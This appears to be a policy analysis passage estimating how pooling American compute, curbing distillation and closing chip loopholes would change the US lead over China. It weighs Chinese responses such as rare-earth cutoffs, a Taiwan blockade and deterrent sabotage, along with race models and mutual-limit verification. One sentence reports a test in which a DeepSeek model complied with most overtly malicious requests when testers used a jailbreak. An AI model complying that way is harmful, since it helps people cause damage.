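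Anthropic claims that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and closing the loopholes in its chip controls. On the assumptions in the middle column, ending all copying would lengthen the lead from about five months to seven. Taking away smuggled and rented chips as well would add about three and a half months, for a total of nearly 11. This is a little below Anthropic's range, although the chip controls would have a larger effect by 2028. The two measures reinforce each other, since taking away the chips would add less than two months if half of each advance still leaked.

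### What secrecy would cost

A pooled project could try to slow copying by keeping its methods secret. At the growth rates used here, better methods account for 56% of the growth in effective compute, so each extra month that China's methods lag adds a little over half a month to the lead. Keeping methods secret for six more months would therefore add at most 3.4 months, and less if Chinese researchers found some of the methods themselves. American companies already publish little, so most of this gain would have to come from preventing leaks and keeping staff.

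Secrecy can also slow the project's own research. Chinese companies publish many of their methods, which American researchers can use, and the project would lose some of those ideas if the companies responded by publishing less. According to Anthropic, Chinese developers are already starting to keep their best models to themselves.

The surest way to prevent distillation is to keep a model away from outside users, but a project without customers would need the government or investors to cover its compute bills, which for Anthropic alone now approach $10 billion a quarter. Milder limits have drawbacks too. O'Shei argues that customers need to see a model's reasoning to notice when an automated task is going wrong, so hiding it lets mistakes run longer. The three agencies advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, which would also give worse answers to honest customers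 wrongly suspected of copying.

Restricting access doesn't guarantee a long delay. Z.ai matched the hacking ability of Mythos Preview in about five months, although Anthropic never put that model on general sale. Z.ai may have had help from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in the meantime.

A project could compromise by using each new model internally for a few months before selling it. A three-month wait would delay copiers by three months, and customers would still get a better model than the best Chinese one. But if the project waited longer than its lead, Chinese companies would be selling an equally good model first.

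## How would the rival respond?

If the United States pooled its compute, China would probably pool its own, which could cancel most or all of the gain. If pooling multiplied the leading American project's compute by 4.5 and the leading Chinese project's by 3, the American lead would grow by about two months, compared with six if China did nothing. China could also restrict exports of rare earths, put pressure on Taiwan or sabotage the American project. Researchers disagree about whether a longer lead would provoke such reactions or give the United States time to be careful.

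### If both countries pool

If both countries pool their compute, the American project's advantage in compute grows only by the ratio of their multipliers. With multipliers of 4.5 and 3, it becomes 1.5 times as large. If compute grows fourfold a year, this adds 3.5 months to the lead when only compute is counted. It adds 2 months if methods also improve threefold a year, and 1.5 months if they improve sixfold.

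The table gives the change in the American lead, in months, with sixfold progress in methods. The multipliers count only chips each project can use.

| American multiplier | China doesn't pool | Chinese multiplier of 2 | Chinese multiplier of 3 | Chinese multiplier of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (the middle estimate) | +4.1 | +1.5 | 0 | −1.9 |
| 4.5 | +5.7 | +3.1 | +1.5 | −0.4 |

The country whose compute is more dispersed gains more when both pool. If both countries pooled all their chips, the American project would have about seven times as much compute as the Chinese one. The effect on the American lead depends on how that compares with the current ratio between the two countries' largest developers. If China's largest developer has 500,000 H100-equivalents, OpenAI has 3.5 times as much, and complete pooling would double the American compute advantage and add 2.6 months to the lead.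 If it has only 200,000, OpenAI has almost nine times as much, and complete pooling would shorten the lead by nearly a month.

China might also use a larger share of its chips. Forethought warns that it could centralise faster and more efficiently than the United States. If China could use three quarters of its chips and the United States half, the American project would have less than five times as much compute as the Chinese one. The American lead would then grow by about a month if the largest Chinese developer has 500,000 H100-equivalents, and shrink by more than two months if it has 200,000.

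But a Chinese national project might lose access to the million or so H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad, because the United States would have a stronger reason to cut off that access. China might also take time to respond, and the United States would have a longer lead in the meantime.

### How far China has gone

In *AI 2027*, China pools first because it is behind. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine that Beijing starts nationalising AI research in mid-2026 and builds a "Centralized Development Zone" at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. The companies share only ideas at first, but by the end of the year they also share model weights and divide work among their data centres.

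The project soon has almost half of China's compute and gets 80% of its new chips. By August 2027 it has about three quarters of the country's compute. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in their notes that much of the rest runs services such as recommendation algorithms or sits in small, scattered clusters. The project also has to combine several kinds of chips, which makes its training software slower and more likely to fail.

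The real Chinese government has not gone nearly so far. Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai were still developing rival models in autumn 2026. The state has focused on infrastructure, including the computing hubs and data-centre clusters of the Eastern Data, Western Compute programme, which Hanso describes. The government's work report in March 2026 called for very large AI computing clusters and closer national monitoring of computing resources, according to Global Neighbours' *China's AI boom is rewiring its power grid*. In May, four government bodies published a plan to secure enough electricity for AI by 2027.

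Better monitoring would make pooling easier, because a government can only pool chips it can find. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives an official total of 788 exaflops for June 2025, equal to roughly 800,000 H100s. At China's usual growth rate, the total would have reached about 1.2 million H100s by the end of the year, well below the 2 million estimated earlier. Some of the difference may be smuggled chips, which their owners have good reason to hide.

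Chinese pooling is a reason against American pooling only to the extent that American pooling causes it. If China would have pooled its compute anyway, the American government would lose some of its lead by doing nothing, and pooling would help it keep that lead.

### Rare earths and export controls

China could also try to slow the American project. It processed 99% of the world's heavy rare earths in 2023, according to ARI's *The Weakest Link*. Manufacturers use these metals in the magnets of data-centre cooling systems and in some computing hardware. In 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, China began requiring licences to export several rare earths.

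If China cut off supplies and delayed half of America's new data-centre capacity by a year, a fully pooled project would fall about a month and a half behind schedule. Stockpiles and other suppliers would probably reduce the delay. China might gain more by threatening a cutoff to make Washington loosen its chip controls. By the earlier estimate, unrestricted sales of advanced chips to China would have shortened the US lead by about four months in 2026 alone.

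China's latest proposal is a set of draft export controls on 23 of its own AI technologies, published in October, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public and does not cover access to models through websites or apps. Chinese AI companies had told visitors to a conference in Shanghai that the government was not pressing them to stop releasing their models openly, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

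These controls would do little to slow an American project, which needs chips much more than it needs Chinese technology. They could stop American researchers from learning some Chinese methods. But the draft also covers running restricted models overseas, so Chinese companies could find it harder to use the chips they rent abroad.

### Taiwan

The United States is much more exposed in Taiwan. In *AI 2027*, TSMC still makes more than 80% of American AI chips in August 2027, and Chinese hawks urge action against the island. Forethought also cites a blockade of Taiwan as one way China might respond to American centralisation.

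Suppose a blockade had stopped all chip shipments from Taiwan throughout 2026, and that Taiwan would otherwise have supplied 80% of America's new chips. The United States would have ended the year with about 18 million H100-equivalents instead of 36 million. This shortfall would have set a fully pooled project back by about three months.

The American lead would have shrunk by less, because China also depends on chips from Taiwan, including many of those it smuggles or rents. With only the chips it makes itself, China would have ended the year with about 3 million H100-equivalents instead of 4.4 million. The American advantage in compute would have been sixfold instead of eightfold, which would have shortened the lead by about one month. The loss might be even smaller, because China would also catch up more slowly if its compute grew more slowly.

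A blockade is therefore a poor way for China to catch up. It would make more sense as a way to delay a system that Chinese leaders thought would put China at America's mercy, if they feared that more than a war.

### Sabotage as deterrence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that countries will have this fear. A country that alone controlled superintelligence might be able to overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons, and its rivals could not rely on a promise that it wouldn't. They would therefore sabotage its project before it succeeded, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as missile strikes on data centres.

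Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each country has a reason not to try for dominance if it knows that its rivals can wreck its project. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI because they expect it to invite sabotage. An attack that stopped a pooled project for four months would cancel the whole gain from pooling in the middle estimate.

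AI projects are vulnerable. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that large data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground, that most AI companies have weak security, and that a powerful country could interrupt chip supplies for months or years. They want countries to make clear that they might attack if a rival let AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own.

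In the RAND Corporation commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argue that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to escape attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful, because the country would have to spend heavily on protection and might avoid the most provocative kinds of research. Their reply suggests that sabotage is more a way to slow a leader down than to stop it.

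A country also has to know when to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that chips and data centres are poor signs of how close a rival is to superintelligence. DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials because much of the progress came from better methods. A country could also see a rival stockpiling chips for a cloud service and think it was racing to superintelligence. This is a particular danger with pooling, since a rival could see a government gathering chips but not tell what they were for.

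The rival may also have too little time to act. David Abecassis argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that AI systems doing their own research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja think it would take months or years. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, question whether one country could gain a decisive advantage when the United States and China are only months apart. If it couldn't, China would have much less reason to attack.

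Nuclear deterrence works differently, as a model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the value of winning is greater than

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

where I is the cost of attacking, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate. If I is 1, D is 100 and π is one half, winning must be worth more than 102. If π falls to a tenth, it must be worth more than 910. Weapons that can survive a first strike therefore make attacking much less attractive.

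In the model's AI race, a country faces the same risk of catastrophe whether or not it holds back, because its rival may build a dangerous system anyway. The damage from a catastrophe therefore gives neither country a reason to wait. The assumption of equal risk is too pessimistic for a country with a long lead, which could slow down and make its system safer without being overtaken.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival could see heavy protection as a drastic escalation. A pooled project would have to choose between spreading its chips over many sites to survive an attack and reassuring China by staying vulnerable and open to inspection.

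### Does a longer lead calm a race?

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model how a lead affects safety. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a catastrophe. The teams also have a level of enmity e, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind a rival winning safely, to 1, where it considers that as bad as a catastrophe.

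Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake it, the follower would have to choose a safety level below s − Δ, so winning would be worth less than s − Δ to the follower. If it let the leader win, the outcome would be worth s × (1 − e). The follower has no reason to overtake as long as the second figure is at least as large as the first, which means the leader can afford

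safety = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of catastrophe is 70%. Doubling the lead cuts the chance to 40%, and so does halving the enmity.

Pooling could therefore make the race safer by lengthening the lead, but a national project meant to beat China might also increase enmity. If it doubled both the lead and the enmity, the danger would stay the same. In the model, a race also becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a leader who can see that a rival is close cuts back on safety. If that is right, mutual monitoring could do harm unless the countries also agreed on limits. However, the model leaves out sabotage, and real teams, unlike those in the model, can change their level of safety as the race goes on.

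Forethought values a longer lead because it would give time to slow down, but it still expects centralisation to intensify the race overall, because China would speed up too. The lead might then be no longer than before.

Anthropic argues that a 12-to-24-month lead would help talks with China on AI safety, while a close race would push companies to release models without proper testing. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a CAISI test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. These are good reasons to want talks, but they don't show that a large lead would bring them about.

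Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also expect a longer lead to give the United States more leverage in negotiations. They think better policy could extend the lead to more than two years. But a leader with more leverage may see less need for an agreement. In *AI 2027*, China wants an arms control treaty because it is behind, but American officials prefer to increase their lead, and China's approaches fail.

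A very long lead could also make an attack more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war among the main dangers of racing. A rival six months behind can still hope to catch up, but one that is two years behind may decide sabotage is its only chance. How the rival reacts will depend on whether it believes the leader could soon dominate it and whether it trusts the leader not to try.

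### A verified mutual limit

People who argue for racing usually treat it as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with these payoffs, in which only the ranking of the numbers matters. The American payoff is listed first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this reasoning leaves out much of the danger of racing, including the risk that even the winner loses control of its AI. If that danger reduced the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2.5, a country that expected its rival to hold back would do best to hold back too. It would still race if it expected its rival to race, so an agreement would depend on each side being able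 to check on the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

Fist and colleagues describe several ways to check how a data centre uses its chips without revealing company secrets. The chips could report what code they are running, inspectors could repeat samples of the calculations, and power meters could help distinguish training from other work. But none of these methods is mature, and by an optimistic count barely 50 people worldwide are working on them. Intelligence agencies would also have to look for data centres that a country had not declared.

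A limit on the size of training runs would be particularly hard to enforce, since Anthropic has trained record-setting models with less than 10^26 FLOP. Huawei's Horinger data centre alone has enough compute for two runs of that size at once. A limit on a country's total compute would be easier to check but would also restrict ordinary uses of AI.

An agreement that set a fixed ceiling on capability would eventually end the American lead, because China would reach the ceiling some months after the United States. If both countries slowed the growth of their compute by the same proportion, the American advantage in chips would last longer and China would need more time to catch up. The United States would therefore probably prefer to limit growth, while China would gain more from a ceiling.

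Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, suggests mutual restraint and reassurance instead of threats of preventive war. It is unclear whether China would agree to a formal limit. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment (2026) find that Chinese officials have pushed back against calls for a slowdown, while the country's technology and policy experts are sceptical but have not rejected the idea. China has also started its own international AI organisation, WAICO, whose 29 founding members include no major Western democracy.
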